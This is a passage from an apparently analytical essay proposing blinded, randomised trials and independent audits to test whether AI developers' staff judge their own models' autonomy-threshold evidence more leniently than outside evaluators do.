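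Readers of AI evidence should therefore report how much each important item changed their minds, because a leaning may show up there even if it does not change the verdict. Otzipka and Volbert also asked half of their participants to compare rival explanations in a structured table, but this made no significant difference, so requiring developers to structure their arguments may not remove a leaning either.

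People also choose which side to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists about death-penalty cases. About 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and this group opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone. Comparing METR's staff with a developer's would likewise combine the effect of the employer with differences in outlook that staff had before they were hired. Randomly assigning neutral experts to a side would isolate the effect of having a side.

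### Sealed evidence packets

An independent organiser could combine these designs in a trial that is small enough to run:

1. For each verdict, the organiser assembles a packet with the evidence and the threshold wording from the day of the decision. It removes the developer's name, verdict and arguments.
2. An outside body with access to the company's records checks that nothing important is missing.
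3. The organiser recruits staff from several developers and several outside bodies, and assigns packets to them at random, perhaps to four readers from each group.
4. A random half of the readers in each group learn which company made the model.
5. Each reader works alone and reports a probability, the highest probability at which they would rule out a crossing, and how much each main item of evidence mattered.
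6. The organiser publishes its plan for analysing the answers before it looks at them.

If the company's name were hidden from everyone, the test could not detect staff favouring their employer's model, because they wouldn't recognise it. Suppose that, with the names hidden, developers' staff put the chance of a crossing at 20% on average and outsiders put it at 25%. With the names shown, outsiders stay at 25%, but staff reading about their own company's models drop to 10%. Five points of the 15-point gap then reflect a general difference in outlook, and the other ten appear only when staff know that the model is theirs. Those ten points could come from loyalty or from knowledge of the model's everyday failings that was not in the packet.

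Some readers will recognise a model from its scores. The organiser can ask all readers to guess the developer, then separately analyse the judgements of those who guess correctly. Hiding names is already practical in smaller AI evaluations. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians and the study's author judged 50 answers from identical packets that concealed which model had written each answer and what automated judges had decided.

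Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle, because staff at one developer would be reading another's private data, which Anthropic's redactions in November were meant to prevent. The organiser could use year-old evidence, replace raw figures with ratios, and let people read the packets only in a secure room. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests showing some material to only part of an audit team, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. It also suggests using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share, although the readers' judgments would then depend on what the summary left out.

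Four companies have already accepted part of this arrangement. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR used their private information in private reports before publishing anything. If the companies refuse to let rivals' staff read such material, former employees could read it instead, though they may differ from current ones.

A cheaper trial would use no private data. Researchers could write fictional packets in the style of real system cards and have a developer hire a random half of the readers while an outside reviewer hires the rest. If the effect were as large as the largest that Murrie and colleagues found, about 23 readers per group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. For an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, the same chance would require about 175 per group. Recruitment could be hard. Otzipka and Volbert wanted 206 participants but had to lower their target after 78 volunteers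 failed basic questions about the field. Such a trial could show whether working for one side changes how experts read autonomy evidence, but not whether developers' real verdicts have been lenient.

### Finding out who was right

A consistent gap between developers and outsiders doesn't show which group is wrong. Suppose developers' staff give an average probability of 10% across 40 models, outsiders give 30%, and later evidence shows that eight of the models (20%) had crossed their thresholds. The staff's average was ten points too low and the outsiders' ten points too high. But with only 40 models, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 36%, so either group's average could still be right.

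Researchers can sometimes check a verdict years later. If the developer has kept the model, they could give it better tools and more time, then see whether it can do the work described in the threshold. Another year of data would make it easier to estimate how fast Anthropic was progressing in July 2026, but it would not settle how much of the acceleration AI caused or which earlier period is the right baseline. Google's phrase "substantially accelerating" is so vague that no later measurement could prove a reader wrong about it.

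Developers also replace models and thresholds quickly, as Anthropic did with its junior-researcher threshold. To get answers sooner, the organiser could also ask readers to forecast, for example, how many of 20 specified week-long research tasks the model will finish without help. If developers' staff repeatedly guess too low, they are underrating their models, and anyone can check this against the results.

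This evidence would be indirect. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remains "notoriously difficult". A model might finish 15 of the 20 tasks and still be unable to do a researcher's job. A reader could also forecast the task results perfectly and still rule out a threshold crossing when most people would consider its probability far too high to do so.

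### What new audits could supply

Several plans for auditing AI developers would give outsiders the evidence such a test needs. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. The lowest matches the best current practice. The second, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the leading companies, relies less on what a company tells the auditor. At the highest level, which is not yet feasible, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

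Their proposals on independence resemble the changes in Gujarat. They want standard contract terms that prevent companies from choosing auditors for their favourable views, other ways of paying for audits, and a body that holds auditors to account. They also want an audit's findings to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold, which would make clear what evidence each verdict relied on. For a test of leniency, auditors would also have to write down a probability before seeing the developer's conclusion.

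AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter from September 2026, comes closest to asking for paired readings. It calls for several evaluators inside each company, with the same access as the senior staff who assess comparable risks. It also asks companies to encourage these evaluators to publish how their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of employees. Companies could request redactions, but only for a limited time and for reasons such as security and intellectual property.

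*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) distinguishes reviews of whether a company follows its framework from reviews of whether the framework is good enough. Neither kind of review necessarily produces a second opinion on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require both kinds of review. Licensed verifiers would see unredacted material and judge whether the largest developers control catastrophic risk well enough, according to a July summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Separate auditors would certify that developers follow their own frameworks, as the Foundation for American Innovation explains. An earlier bill would have the Department of Energy arrange "blind model evaluations" where feasible, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into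 frontier AI*.

Voluntary audits may start sooner. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but have set no deadline for the auditors to finish. If these auditors recorded a probability for every autonomy verdict, they would create paired readings at six companies. The probabilities would be essential because, with the correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier, any number of yes-or-no disagreements from six companies would provide no more information than 20 independent ones.
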